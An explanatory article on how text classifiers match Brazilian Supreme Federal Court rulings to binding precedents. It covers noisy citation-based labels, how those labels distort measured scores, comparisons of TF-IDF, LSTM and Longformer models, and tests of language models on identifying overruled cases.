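# Text classifiers that trace precedent in courts, and their effect on the consistency and reliability of rulings

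## Precedent, and why courts want machines to trace it

Text classifiers that trace precedent are programs that read a court document and report which earlier ruling, or which official rule drawn from earlier rulings, the case falls under. A precedent is a court's decision on a disputed point of law that carries weight when the same point comes up again. Judges, clerks and lawyers have traditionally searched for the right precedent themselves, but courts with very large caseloads have begun to give part of this work to software. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal, or STF) built a system called Victor to sort its appeals, and Chinese judges must search for similar rulings before deciding certain kinds of case. Researchers also use these techniques to study what happens to a precedent after a court issues it.

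Whether such tools do any good depends on what a precedent demands of a judge, which is less mechanical than it sounds.

### Binding precedent, persuasive precedent and distinguishing

*Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a precedent as a ruling in a case where the court had to settle what the law is. Most rulings are not precedents, because the parties agree on the law and the court only has to decide whose account of the facts to believe. In the entry's running example, a trustee, who holds property on another person's behalf, wrongfully gives that property to someone who accepts it in good faith and pays nothing. Suppose the court rules that anyone who (i) receives trust property (ii) transferred in breach of trust (iii) without paying for it must give it back. Later courts have to respect that ruling, which is called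 the *ratio decidendi*. They don't have to respect the judges' other remarks, which are called *obiter dicta*.

The ratio's force depends on which court is reading it. Hardisty's *Reflections On Stare Decisis* describes courts as sorting precedents into two categories, "binding" and merely "persuasive". A persuasive precedent is evidence about the law, because a competent court that heard full argument is probably right, but a later judge who finds the reasoning poor may decide otherwise. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a lower-court judge must follow a binding precedent even when convinced that the higher court got the law wrong. A federal trial judge in the United States, for example, must follow the court of appeals for the judge's own circuit but may treat a ruling from another circuit as merely persuasive. Only some courts can overrule an earlier decision,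 which strips it of its binding status.

A court that cannot overrule a precedent can still *distinguish* it, by pointing to a fact that the earlier case lacked and arguing that this fact justifies a different result. Suppose a second recipient of trust property also paid nothing, but relied on the gift and pledged it as security for a loan. All three conditions of the first ruling hold, but the court may let her keep the property by ruling that a recipient who has relied on the transfer to her own disadvantage need not return it. The new ruling must retain every condition of the old one and still produce the old result on the old facts. A later court must therefore follow the precedent or distinguish it, and a lawyer who argues that a precedent does not fit is often asking the court to distinguish it.

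The lawyer can also argue about how broadly the first ruling applies. In a well-known British case, someone fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable although the two had no contract. That could be a precedent about drinks, about anything people consume, or about any carelessly made article that can injure. Judgments rarely contain a sentence that settles this, so readers have to work it out from the reasoning as a whole.

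Both moves are difficult for a program that compares texts. The fact that separates two cases may take up one line in fifty pages, and the earlier ruling may not mention it at all. Two documents can share nearly all their vocabulary even when the cases they describe should be decided in opposite ways.

### Brazil's binding precedents

Civil-law countries, whose law rests on codes, officially avoid the problem. In France, the official view is that legislators make law and judges apply it. A French judgment on civil wrongs must cite at least one of five short articles of the Code Civil, and it does not mention earlier cases. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, lawyers regularly cite to the French courts a vast body of decisions interpreting those articles. Judges therefore make much of this law in substance, if not in form.

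Brazil has the same kind of legal system, but it wrote binding precedent into its constitution, largely because of the volume of cases. STF decisions did not serve as authority for lower courts, so the same questions kept returning. *LegalVis* (Resck, Ponciano and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 100 million cases were pending across the Brazilian judiciary in 2004, and that the STF made more than a million decisions between 2011 and 2020. With eleven justices, that is roughly 9,000 decisions per justice per year. Many of these disputes are nearly identical. According to the social security ministry's *Informe Técnico Nº 2/2026* (Ministério da Previdência Social, 2026), a later precedent, number 33, condensed the position the STF had taken in thousands of separate petitions from public servants who sought special retirement terms for unhealthy work and had no statute to rely on.

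Congress's answer was Constitutional Amendment 45 of 2004, which created the *súmula vinculante*, a numbered one-sentence rule that in English usually goes by the name of binding precedent. Article 103-A, in the Federal Supreme Court's *Constitution of the Federative Republic of Brazil* (2022), an official translation, lets the STF issue one by a vote of two thirds of its members, after repeated decisions on a constitutional matter. From publication it binds the lower courts and the public administration at federal, state and local level. Tinarrage, Ennes and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court*, list three conditions that the subject has to meet:

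1. Courts currently disagree about it, among themselves or with the public administration.
2. The disagreement carries a risk of serious legal uncertainty.
3. It is producing a significant multiplication of lawsuits on an identical question.

The same amendment, the Congresso Nacional's *Emenda Constitucional 45* (2004), added a right to proceedings of reasonable length, which suggests that legislators were worried about delays.

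The STF approved its first binding precedents (súmulas) on 30 May 2007 and had issued 58 by 2020, the number that most of the research uses. A handbook by Cavalcante (2026) lists súmulas up to number 63, and the court is scheduled to judge another proposed súmula on 11 December 2026, according to Jornal de Brasília's *STF marca julgamento de súmula contra 'pautas-bomba' para 11/12* (2026). A general duty to follow precedents came later than the súmulas. In the STF's *ADI 6188 / DF*, the justices traced this duty to the Civil Procedure Code of 2015.

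Five of these rules recur in the research, because STF decisions cite them so often:

- Number 11 allows handcuffs only where the police anticipate some risk.
- Number 14 gives people under criminal investigation, and their lawyers, access to the documented evidence.
- Number 17 rules out late-payment interest for the time that a public body takes to pay a court-ordered debt.
- Number 26 lets people convicted of "heinous crimes" move from closed prison to a more open regime.
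- Number 37 forbids judges to raise public servants' pay on grounds of equal treatment, since judges have no legislative function.

Number 37 also shows how a persuasive rule can become binding. The STF already had the rule as an ordinary súmula, number 339, and voted in October 2014 to make it binding.

When a precedent is a one-sentence rule with a number, the builder of a classifier does not have to reconstruct a ratio, and the list of possible answers is short. Judges must still distinguish cases, however. Maués, Fonseca and Rêgo argue in *Súmula Vinculante e Direito à Igualdade* that a judge applying a súmula must look at the circumstances of each case, to protect both the right to equal treatment and the right to unequal treatment where the facts call for it. For example, a public servant might sue for a raise that a statute already grants. The petition will mention salaries, public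 servants and equality, like many claims that precedent 37 defeats, but the precedent does not bar this one because it forbids only raises that have no basis in law.

Two other Brazilian devices often come up alongside the súmulas. The first, *general repercussion*, also dates from the 2004 amendment. It requires a party bringing an extraordinary appeal, the usual route to the STF on a constitutional question, to show that the question matters beyond the parties. The STF numbers each question it accepts as a *theme*, groups similar appeals under it and fixes a thesis that answers it. TRF6's *Informativo N. 058/2026* (2026), a regional federal court's bulletin, summarises Theme 1444, which concerns whether balances in the workers' severance fund must keep pace with inflation. The thesis upholds the statutory formula, provided that savers get at least the official inflation rate. The numbering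 had reached at least 1466 by August 2026, when TRF2, another regional court, published its *Boletim NUGEPNAC 59* (2026).

The *reclamação* is a complaint filed directly with the STF alleging that a lower court or public body has disregarded the STF's authority or a binding precedent. Under Article 103-A, a party can file one if a judge ignored the applicable súmula or applied one that did not fit, so Brazilian law treats a wrong match as seriously as a missed one. If the complaint succeeds, the STF annuls the administrative act or overturns the ruling and orders a new decision, with or without the súmula.

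### Detecting a citation, matching a precedent, retrieving similar cases

Programs said to "find precedents" do quite different jobs. The easiest is detecting an explicit citation. If a justice writes "Súmula Vinculante 37", a text search will find it without analyzing anything about pay disputes, the subject of that precedent.

Deciding whether a case falls under a known precedent is harder, because the document may never name the precedent. Resck and colleagues use the term *potential citation* for a document that should have cited the precedent but did not. This is a classification task because the possible answers are fixed in advance (one of the súmulas or none). A clerk faces the same task when a new appeal arrives.

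In similar-case retrieval, the program starts from a case, with no list of rules to choose from, and searches a large collection for rulings that resemble it in facts, issues or law. The reader then interprets them. A widely used Chinese benchmark tests a smaller version of this task with groups of three Supreme People's Court decisions, where the program must determine whether the first is more like the second or the third. Tinarrage and colleagues consider this easier than searching a huge collection in which nobody has marked the right answers.

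In practice, the tasks overlap. Tinarrage and colleagues wanted to find the STF's rulings on the subject of each precedent, including rulings that predate the precedent and so could not cite it. They turned this retrieval problem into classification by training a program on the rulings that cite a precedent and then running it on the rest. The approach is sensible, but the program's success at recognising rulings that cite precedent 37 is only indirect evidence that it can recognise rulings that concern it without citing it.

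### Reading a classifier's score

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign texts to categories. Each example's *label* is its recorded category, here usually the precedent that the text cites. Developers train the program on some of the examples, the *training set*, and measure it on the rest, the *test set*, which they hold back so that memorising the examples does not help. For each new text, the classifier typically produces a score, say between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the *threshold* above which a score counts as a match.

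Imagine a search through 1,000 rulings for those that fall under precedent 37. Careful readers have been through the whole pile and know that 50 of them do. With the threshold at 0.5 the classifier reports 60 rulings, of which 40 are right. *Precision*, the share of reported matches that are right, is 40 out of 60, or 67%. *Recall*, the share of true matches that the search finds, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The *F1 score* combines the two as their harmonic mean:

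F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.73

The F1 score uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of the two figures. A program that reported all 1,000 rulings would have perfect recall and 5% precision. Their ordinary average is above 50%, but the F1 score is below 10%.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other:

| Threshold | Reported | Right | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
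|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 | 27 | 23 | 90% | 54% | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 67% | 80% | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 150 | 48 | 2 | 32% | 96% | 0.48 |

Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 rulings that the program sorts correctly, is a poor guide here. At the middle threshold it is 97%, but a program that reported nothing would reach 95%.

A court also cannot choose the best threshold by F1 score alone. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 finds eight more true matches but also 82 more false ones. A clerk who carefully reads every ruling the classifier reports will waste some time on the false matches, but if nobody reads them, 102 litigants may have their cases placed under a rule that does not apply to them.

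### Consistency and reliability

Courts do not want F1 scores for their own sake. They want better rulings, and "better" has two meanings here. *Consistency* is agreement between rulings: like cases receive like results. *Reliability* is a matter of each ruling's footing, whether it rests on the precedent that in law applies to it. (This is narrower than justice. The precedent may itself be a bad one, and a judge who is bound by it and follows it still rules reliably in this sense.)

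The 2004 reform openly aimed at consistency. Tinarrage and colleagues describe the binding precedent as an attempt to stop courts from deciding identical cases differently, which would violate the constitutional guarantee of equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that consistency is some reason to treat past decisions as a source of law, but argues that it does not justify repeating a wrong one.

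A classifier can make rulings more consistent without making them more reliable, or more reliable without making them more consistent. Suppose 100 public servants each sue for a raise that a statute already grants. Judges working unaided decide 70 of the cases correctly and wrongly dismiss the other 30 under precedent 37. If a classifier then matches all 100 cases to precedent 37 and the judges follow it, the rulings become perfectly consistent but are all wrong. Suppose instead that every court initially makes the same mistake and all 100 claims fail. If a better classifier reaches some of the courts and 40 of the claims now succeed, reliability rises from zero to 40%, but the rulings become less consistent because claimants win or lose depending on which court they filed in.

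## How citations become training labels, and how the labels go wrong

A classifier that matches cases to precedents needs thousands of examples labeled with the correct precedent. Lawyers could read the rulings and label them, but the collection used in the Brazilian studies, assembled by the research project Supremo em Números, holds more than 2.5 million STF documents. At five minutes a document, one lawyer would need more than a hundred working years. The researchers therefore used the justices' own citations as labels.

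### From a pattern search to a label

A *regular expression* is a search pattern that matches any string of a given form. A pattern for these citations might accept the words "Súmula Vinculante", then optionally an abbreviation of "number", then one or two digits. The digits become the label. Before training, the developers delete the matched text so that the program has to infer the precedent from the rest.

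Tinarrage and colleagues ran such a search over rulings from 1989 to 2018 and kept those that cite at least one of the ten most-cited precedents (3, 4, 10, 11, 14, 17, 20, 26, 33 and 37). This left 29,743 of the 634,068 rulings filed under administrative law (480,903), criminal procedure (106,537) and criminal law (46,628), so fewer than one in twenty has a label.

The study concentrates on five of the ten precedents:

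| Precedent | Subject | Rulings citing it | Of which cite another precedent too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Handcuffs | 830 | 42 (5%) |
| 14 | Access to evidence | 1,601 | 62 (4%) |
| 17 | Interest on court-ordered debts | 856 | 16 (2%) |
| 26 | Prison regime for heinous crimes | 954 | 188 (20%) |
| 37 | Public servants' pay | 3,984 | 895 (22%) |
| All ten | | 29,743 | 1,209 (4%) |

For each of the five precedents, a ruling that cites it is a positive example, and a ruling that cites only others among the ten is a negative one. No lawyer annotated the training rulings, and Tinarrage and colleagues say that expert annotation would improve the work. Each label therefore records whether the precedent's number appears somewhere in the ruling, but a clerk wants to know whether the precedent applies to the case.

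### Citations that the search misses

The simplest failure occurs when a ruling cites a precedent by a name that the pattern's author did not think of. STF justices sometimes call a binding precedent a "verbete vinculante", a "binding entry" of the court's collected precedents. Resck and colleagues had not included this phrase in their labelling, so rulings that used it were recorded as citing nothing. They found the problem in a complaint from September 2013 about precedent 10, which protects the rule that only a court's full bench may hold a statute unconstitutional. Their classifier gave the complaint a score of 0.91 for that precedent, and when they read the text they found an explicit reference to "binding entry" number 10, so the label was wrong. They would have missed the error at 0.95, the threshold they used for most of their analysis.

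Adding the phrase to the pattern fixes that case, but the STF has no standard form of citation, and Tinarrage and colleagues warn of *indirect citations*, references that no search pattern can capture. The same rule may also appear under another number. An appeal from February 2013 quotes the ordinary súmula 339, which was made into precedent 37 twenty months later. The two texts are almost the same and their legal content is identical, but a search for precedent 37 misses the appeal.

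Rulings that apply a rule without naming it are harder to catch. In November 2004 the STF decided an appeal about using the minimum wage as an index for other payments. Precedent 4, issued in April 2008, restricts that practice. Resck and colleagues judged that the ruling and the precedent rest on the same reasoning, though they share little wording. The ruling could not cite Precedent 4, which did not exist yet, but a justice can also apply an existing precedent without citing its number. When Resck and colleagues ran their classifier on 30,000 documents with no recorded citation, 1,180 of them scored 0.95 or more for one of the ten precedents. Some of these are surely false alarms, and nobody has read them all. One of the six legal experts who tried the system said a few suggestions seemed only loosely related to the precedent. Even so, there are too many high-scoring documents to assume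 that no precedent applies to an unlabelled ruling.

For rulings issued after a precedent's publication, Tinarrage and colleagues treat the recorded citations as the truth, reasoning that a ruling on the subject would probably cite the precedent. This is plausible for the STF, whose justices wrote the precedent and have little reason to hide it. The assumption cannot help with earlier rulings, which the researchers most wanted to find.

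Searching for subject words instead of citations also causes errors. After 2016 the number of STF rulings containing the word "handcuffs" jumped, but citations of precedent 11 did not rise. The extra rulings were about súmula 279, an ordinary precedent that bars the STF from re-examining evidence in an extraordinary appeal. They cited an earlier case, ARE 965.920, in which the defendant's complaint was about handcuffs. Labeling by keyword would have assigned them all to precedent 11.

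### Citations that do not apply the precedent

Even when the search finds a genuine citation, the court may not have decided anything about the precedent's subject. Tinarrage and colleagues distinguish *citations by merit*, where the precedent matters to the justice's reasoning, from *procedural citations*, which only help to justify the next formal step. Drawing on earlier research, they classify most of the STF's citations of precedent as procedural.

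For example, the researchers read some of the 830 rulings that cite precedent 11 and found that many explained only that a reclamação was the wrong way to bring the matter before the court. The justices never considered whether the police had good reason to use handcuffs. In cases citing precedent 26, the prisoner has sometimes already moved to a more open regime by the time the complaint arrives, which leaves nothing to decide. A classifier trained on such rulings may learn words about dismissal as well as words about handcuffs or prisons. There is a little evidence that this happened, because in a small share of the rulings on precedent 11, the Portuguese words for "procedural ruling" and "complaint" were among those that pushed one of the models towards a match.

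Other rulings cite a precedent only to say that it does not apply. A lower court in the state of Acre gave temporary teachers 45 days of holiday, the same as tenured teachers, on grounds of equal treatment. The state complained to the STF that this violated precedent 37. The STF rejected the complaints because precedent 37 concerns pay rises, not holidays. These cases produced a visible peak in citations of the precedent in 2015. The search labels all of them 37, so the classifier is trained on them as examples of precedent 37 cases even though the STF ruled that the precedent did not apply.

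The same label can also cover opposite results. Lawyers for people who are not under investigation have relied on precedent 14 to ask for investigation files that may concern their clients, and the STF has granted some of these requests and denied others. Congress amended the constitution's rules on late-payment interest one month after the STF issued precedent 17, and some justices now regard that precedent as superseded. The prevailing view, which Justice Rosa Weber set out in 2016, is that it still stands. A ruling that cites precedent 17 as superseded gets the same label as one that enforces it.

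Whether these count as errors depends on what the tool is for. A historian who wants to know how often litigants argued about precedent 37 should keep the Acre cases. A court that wants to sort new appeals should leave them out, because a classifier trained on them may send another teacher's holiday claim to a rule about salaries. Tinarrage and colleagues were closer to the historian's position, and they say future models should detect whether a precedent supports an argument, counters one or gives context in a ruling.

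### Rulings that cite several precedents

Of the 29,743 rulings, 1,116 cite exactly two binding precedents and 93 cite three or more. Resck and colleagues describe the rulings in a set of the same size, from the same collection, as citing one precedent each. But they also count 31,070 citations in that set, which contradicts their description because it is more than one per ruling.

The surplus is 1,327 citations. Rulings with exactly two precedents would account for 1,116 of these, and the 93 rulings with three or more would account for at least another 186, which makes 1,302. A few rulings that cite four or five would supply the remaining 25. So the set almost certainly includes the rulings with several citations. The slip may not have affected the classifier. Resck and colleagues trained and tested it on a smaller sample of 6,730 rulings, and they report leaving multiple citations out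 of that sample.

Leaving out rulings that cite more than one precedent makes the task simpler but less realistic. It removes only 4% of rulings across the whole collection, but it would remove more than a fifth of those for precedent 37, and these may well be the cases where two rules apply and a clerk most needs help. If they are kept, a program that must choose a single precedent per document can never be fully right about a ruling that cites two. Tinarrage and colleagues kept them and trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each precedent, so that one ruling could match several.

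The labels still don't show which part of the text relates to which precedent. Suppose a ruling has ten pages on a prisoner's regime and one paragraph on handcuffs. It gets label 26 for the regime and label 11 for the handcuffs, with equal weight, so the classifier for precedent 11 has to learn about handcuffs from a document that is mostly about prisons.

Faults in the collection add to the noise. Resck and colleagues found documents with different titles but the same text, which repeat any mistake in the first copy. Other documents had no valid date and were dated January 1970 in the data, so the record didn't show whether they were older or newer than the precedent.

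### How missing labels distort the scores

Developers use the same labels to test a classifier as to train it, so a wrong label also makes the test wrong. In the earlier imaginary search for the 50 rulings that fall under precedent 37, the classifier reports 60 and gets 40 right.

Now suppose the only labels come from a pattern search rather than a careful reader. Of the 50 rulings that fall under the precedent, 30 name it and 20 apply it without naming it. The classifier learned from rulings that name the precedent, so it does better on those, finding 27 of the 30 but only 13 of the 20. The test counts those 13 as false matches because the search didn't label them. Measured precision is therefore 27 out of 60, or 45%, against a true figure of 67%. Measured recall is 27 out of 30, or 90%, which is higher than the true 80% because the labels also leave out the seven rulings that the classifier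 missed among the 20.

Suppose the developer then improves the classifier so that it finds all 20 silent rulings and changes nothing else:

| Classifier | Judged by | Reported | Counted as right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Careful readers | 60 | 40 | 67% | 80% | 0.73 |
| Original | Citation labels | 60 | 27 | 45% | 90% | 0.60 |
| Improved | Careful readers | 67 | 47 | 70% | 94% | 0.80 |
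| Improved | Citation labels | 67 | 27 | 40% | 90% | 0.56 |

The improved classifier is better on every measure when scored against the correct labels, but its F1 score against the flawed labels falls from 0.60 to 0.56. A developer who trusted the flawed labels would reject the improvement.

False positive labels have the opposite effect. If the test set wrongly labels the Acre holiday cases as 37, a classifier that correctly does not match them to 37 gets a lower recall score.

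The distortion in the table is largely absent from Tinarrage and colleagues' test set, but only because every ruling in that set names at least one of the ten precedents.

### Labels for how a later case treats an earlier one

Better labels would record how the later court used a precedent, as well as whether it cited it. Checking quotations partly improves the labels. For *AutoLAW*, Mahari (2021) extracted 13.8 million citations from 1.7 million opinions of United States federal courts. Of these, 7.4 million came with a quoted passage, which Mahari matched against the text of the cited opinion to remove inaccurate citations. This protects against wrong case names and garbled references, and it ties the label to one passage rather than a whole case. It does not show whether the judge quoted the passage to follow it or to explain why it did not apply.

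American lawyers have long paid for *citators*, databases that flag whether later cases have overruled, criticised or otherwise treated an earlier one negatively. These flags could serve as ready-made training labels, so their accuracy matters. Paul Hellyer compared three citators, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite, in a 2018 study that Niedringhaus reviewed in *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019). Hellyer examined 357 pairs of cases in which at least one citator had flagged negative treatment. All three agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of them, or 15%, according to beSpacific's notice of the review. By Hellyer's reading, Shepard's and KeyCite had each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two thirds. Hellyer concluded that a lawyer's result depends mainly on which citator the lawyer uses.

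The sample understates how often the citators agree in everyday use, because it leaves out all the pairs that none of them flagged. It also excludes any negative treatment that all three missed, so some errors go uncounted. The products may have changed since 2018. But these were commercial services that lawyers paid for, and they disagreed on a question that lawyers regard as basic, so a researcher who takes treatment labels from one citator should expect a good number of them to be wrong.

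Overruling should be the easiest treatment to label, because a court that overrules a case often says so explicitly. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) describes an older test made up of single sentences from judicial opinions. Attorneys picked out the sentences that overrule something, and the negative examples were chosen at random. Language models do very well on this test, but a random sentence is rarely hard to distinguish from one that overrules a case, and in practice somebody first has to find the overruling sentence in the opinion.

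Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, instead gave five language models the full opinions and asked which case or cases each opinion overruled. They used 236 pairs of United States Supreme Court decisions in which a majority had explicitly overruled the earlier case. The median opinion was about 17,600 words long, including dissents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete answer 73% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5 71%. Some wrong answers were incomplete, such as one that listed only one of the two cases overruled in *Payne v. Tennessee*. Others gave a case that the opinion mentioned but did not overrule. In one answer, a 1914 decision had overruled a 1925 decision.

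The researchers also named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier. GPT-5 returned "yes" for 178 of the 236 pairs, a wrong "no" for 55, and "unknown" for 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned "yes" for only 100 and "unknown" for 131. Gemini's errors are easier to correct in labelling because a person can review the unknowns, while GPT-5's 55 wrong answers would enter the data unnoticed.

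Accuracy also varied with the age of the cases. GPT-5 identified the overruled case in 82% of pairs from 1954 onwards but in 35% of pairs from before 1882, of which there were only 17. All five models date from 2025 and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the percentages are probably out of date.

Newer models will not fix the flaw in the design of the yes-or-no test. The right answer was always yes, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%. Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the cases as a check, and the two best models correctly answered no every time, but the dates alone are enough to get that answer. The test left out precedents that a later court had merely distinguished or limited, so the results don't show how often a model would report an overruling where the court had only distinguished the case. This is the mistake most likely to spoil a set of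 treatment labels.

Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) used language models to create the labels in *CaseFacts*, a dataset of 6,294 plain-language claims about American law. Each claim is marked as supported by a Supreme Court ruling, refuted by one, or resting on an overruled one. To find overrulings, they had a model compare claims drawn from different cases and flag contradictions. In a further prompt, which included the dates of both rulings, they asked whether the later case had overruled the earlier one. They then kept a pair only if the later case had a suitable recorded outcome, such as "reversed". That outcome is weak evidence of an overruling, because it normally means that the Supreme Court overturned the lower court's judgment in the same case, which it can do without overruling any of its own precedents.

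The human check was consistent with that worry. Two annotators accepted about 90% of the supported and refuted claims but only about 75% of the overruled ones (44 of 59). On 100 claims that both read, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.637, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An attorney who reviewed 50 of the test claims found nothing wrong with them. The 457 overruled claims in the training set were not checked this way, and if they are of the same quality, more than 100 would fail.

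Putta and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, by then an old model, on the 500 checked claims. It chose the right verdict 60% of the time, and 57% when it could search the web. Answering "supported" every time would have scored 56%.

Their labels also miss precedents that Congress has overridden by statute, as they acknowledge. The labels cover only Supreme Court rulings, so these precedents still count as good law. A Brazilian dataset built from STF citations has the same weakness, and the dispute over precedent 17 began when the legislature made this kind of change a month after the court ruled.

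## How a classifier matches a case to a precedent

Developers have to turn each ruling into numbers before they can train a classifier, because a classifier can only do arithmetic. Tinarrage and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on the same STF rulings. An imaginary ruling helps show how these methods differ. It is 1,000 words long, close to the median for the study's labelled collection, and concerns a man who stood trial in handcuffs. The justice cited precedent 11, but the developer has deleted the citation.

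### Counting and weighting words

The simplest method counts words and ignores their order. *TF-IDF* (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives a word a high value if it is common in the ruling but rare in the collection:

TF-IDF = (times the word occurs ÷ words in the ruling) × ln(rulings in the collection ÷ rulings that contain the word)

Of the 634,068 rulings on administrative and criminal law, 1,056 contain the Portuguese for "handcuffs" or "handcuffed", and 52,465 contain "uso" ("use"). Suppose the imaginary ruling has "handcuffs" eight times and "use" ten times:

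| Word | Frequency in the ruling | Rarity in the collection | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| handcuffs | 8 ÷ 1,000 | ln(634,068 ÷ 1,056) = 6.40 | 0.0512 |
| use | 10 ÷ 1,000 | ln(634,068 ÷ 52,465) = 2.49 | 0.0249 |

"Handcuffs" ends up with twice the value of "use", although it occurs less often. A word that appears in every ruling gets zero, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. (The researchers trained their classifiers on the smaller labelled collection, where the counts differ, but the calculation works the same way.)

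The ruling is now a long list of values, one for each word in the vocabulary, and most of them are zero. A *linear support vector machine*, or SVM, gives every word a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight × value) for each word, summed, + a fixed offset

A score above zero counts as a match. During training, the SVM searches for weights that define a boundary between the rulings citing precedent 11 and the others, with the widest possible gap between the two groups. Only the rulings closest to the boundary affect where it lies. For precedent 11, "handcuffs" received the largest weight. On a scale where that weight is 1, "handcuffed" has 0.41, "use" 0.40, "nullity" 0.29 and "court hearing" 0.28.

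Using only the two words from the table and an invented offset of −0.03, the classifier gives the imaginary ruling a score of 0.0512 × 1 + 0.0249 × 0.40 − 0.03 = 0.031 and counts it as a match. A ruling on the use of public land that contains "use" just as often but never "handcuffs" scores −0.020, so the classifier rejects it.

This score is a distance from the boundary. Developers usually convert it to a probability between 0 and 1 by fitting a curve, a step called Platt scaling. The calculation does not use word order, so a ruling that condemns the use of handcuffs and one that approves it can get almost the same score.

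### Taking the order of words into account

A *recurrent network* processes the ruling one word at a time and keeps a running memory, which is a list of numbers. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), trained components called gates control how much of the old memory the network keeps at each new word and how much of the new word it adds. The network can therefore respond to "use" differently when "handcuffs" follows. Tinarrage and colleagues built their LSTM with two layers of 128 units and did not train it on any other text first, so it learned legal Portuguese only from the labelled rulings. It had separate entries for the 10,000 most common words, and all rarer words shared 1,000 entries.

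A *transformer* uses a mechanism called attention to compare the tokens of a text, which are words or pieces of words, directly with one another. If every token is compared with every other, a text of 4,096 tokens needs almost 17 million comparisons, and BERT, a popular early transformer, accepts only 512 tokens. Longformer compares each token only with its neighbours, which cuts the number to about 2 million with a window of 512 tokens, for example. The classification relies on one special token, which is still compared with the whole text. Longformer's developers had pre-trained it on English, and Tinarrage and colleagues then *fine-tuned* it, or trained it further, on the Portuguese rulings. Fine-tuning took about 14 hours per precedent on graphics processors, whereas the TF-IDF classifiers ran on an ordinary processor.

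Current language models are also transformers, but they are much larger, are trained on text in many languages, and accept far longer documents. A developer can give one the wording of precedent 11 and the complete ruling and ask whether the precedent applies, without providing any labelled examples. Related *embedding models* convert a text into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A good embedding model places "handcuffs" and "shackles" close together, whereas TF-IDF treats them as being as unrelated as "handcuffs" and "pensions".

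### One yes-or-no classifier per precedent

With any of these methods, a developer can train one classifier to choose among all the precedents or, as Tinarrage and colleagues did, a separate yes-or-no classifier for each. Separate classifiers are useful when a ruling cites several precedents or when the precedents' subjects overlap. For example, some claims involve both late-payment interest (precedent 17) and public servants' pay (precedent 37).

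A single classifier normally divides a probability of 1 among the possible precedents. If the evidence for precedents 17 and 37 is equally strong, each gets about 0.5, and neither passes a strict threshold. If each precedent has its own classifier, both can score 0.98.

Training a separate classifier for each precedent does not fully separate the precedents, because the developer still uses rulings that cite only precedent 37 as negative examples when training the classifier for precedent 17. It also takes more work, since each precedent needs its own training run and threshold. Many of the 58 precedents have too few citations to train a classifier.

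### Test scores, and why word counts did so well

Tinarrage and colleagues held back a tenth of the labelled rulings, almost 3,000, as a test set. They also tried a keyword search, using words that legal experts had helped them choose from each precedent's text. These are the F1 scores, in per cent:

| Precedent | TF-IDF with SVM | LSTM | Longformer | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (handcuffs) | 98.2 | 91.1 | 95.1 | 91.6 |
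| 14 (access to evidence) | 99.1 | 94.9 | 98.1 | 78.7 |
| 17 (interest on debts) | 98.8 | 95.2 | 98.8 | 92.9 |
| 26 (prison regime) | 98.9 | 97.8 | 94.6 | 76.9 |
| 37 (public servants' pay) | 96.9 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 86.7 |

The trained models' results differ by only a few rulings. About 83 of the test rulings cite precedent 11. The published precision and recall imply that the SVM found 81 of them with one false match, Longformer found 77 with two, and the LSTM found 77 with nine. Longformer might score higher than the SVM on a different random sample of test rulings.

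The keyword search is weaker because it consistently misses many rulings, including about 35 of the 95 that cite precedent 26, although its matches are nearly always right. A *random forest*, which takes a vote among many decision trees, had the same weakness. With TF-IDF values as input, its precision was 100% for four precedents and 98.7% for the fifth, but its recall for precedent 26 was only 75%.

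Word counts probably did so well because the test was easy for them. Every test ruling cites at least one of ten precedents on quite different subjects, so a word like "handcuffs" distinguishes a ruling from those on salaries and pensions. Of the 25 words that mattered most to the TF-IDF classifiers, 20 appear in the precedents themselves or are grammatical variants of words that do. In an earlier study of the ten precedents, Resck and colleagues found that simple classifiers relying on the presence of specific words were right more than 85% of the time. Different methods picked out different words, so the rulings must contain many clues, any one of which is enough to identify the precedent.

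The neural models were also at a disadvantage, because the LSTM had fewer than 700 positive examples of precedent 11 to learn from and Longformer was pre-trained on English. The scores therefore don't show that word counts would beat a model pre-trained on Portuguese. The cut-off at 4,096 tokens was a minor handicap, since it shortened less than 1% of the rulings for the LSTM and 6% for Longformer.

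Two later studies tested other models on different Brazilian tasks. In *Arquiteturas híbridas explicáveis com modelos lineares e LLMs*, Bertho (2025) sorted STF case documents into six types, such as appeals and judgments. TF-IDF with an SVM averaged an F1 score of about 0.82 across the types, and two fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 language model did only slightly better. In *LegalBench-BR*, Carvalho Neto (2026) sorted appeals from the state of Santa Catarina into five areas of law. A fine-tuned Portuguese version of BERT classified 87.6% of them correctly, 22 percentage points more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 28 points more than OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

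Carvalho Neto's results support trying a cheap, specialised classifier first, especially when the categories have distinctive vocabularies. The conclusion that general-purpose language models cannot replace specialised ones for this work goes too far, because both commercial models were small and already old when the study appeared.

### LegalVis and its trial with legal experts

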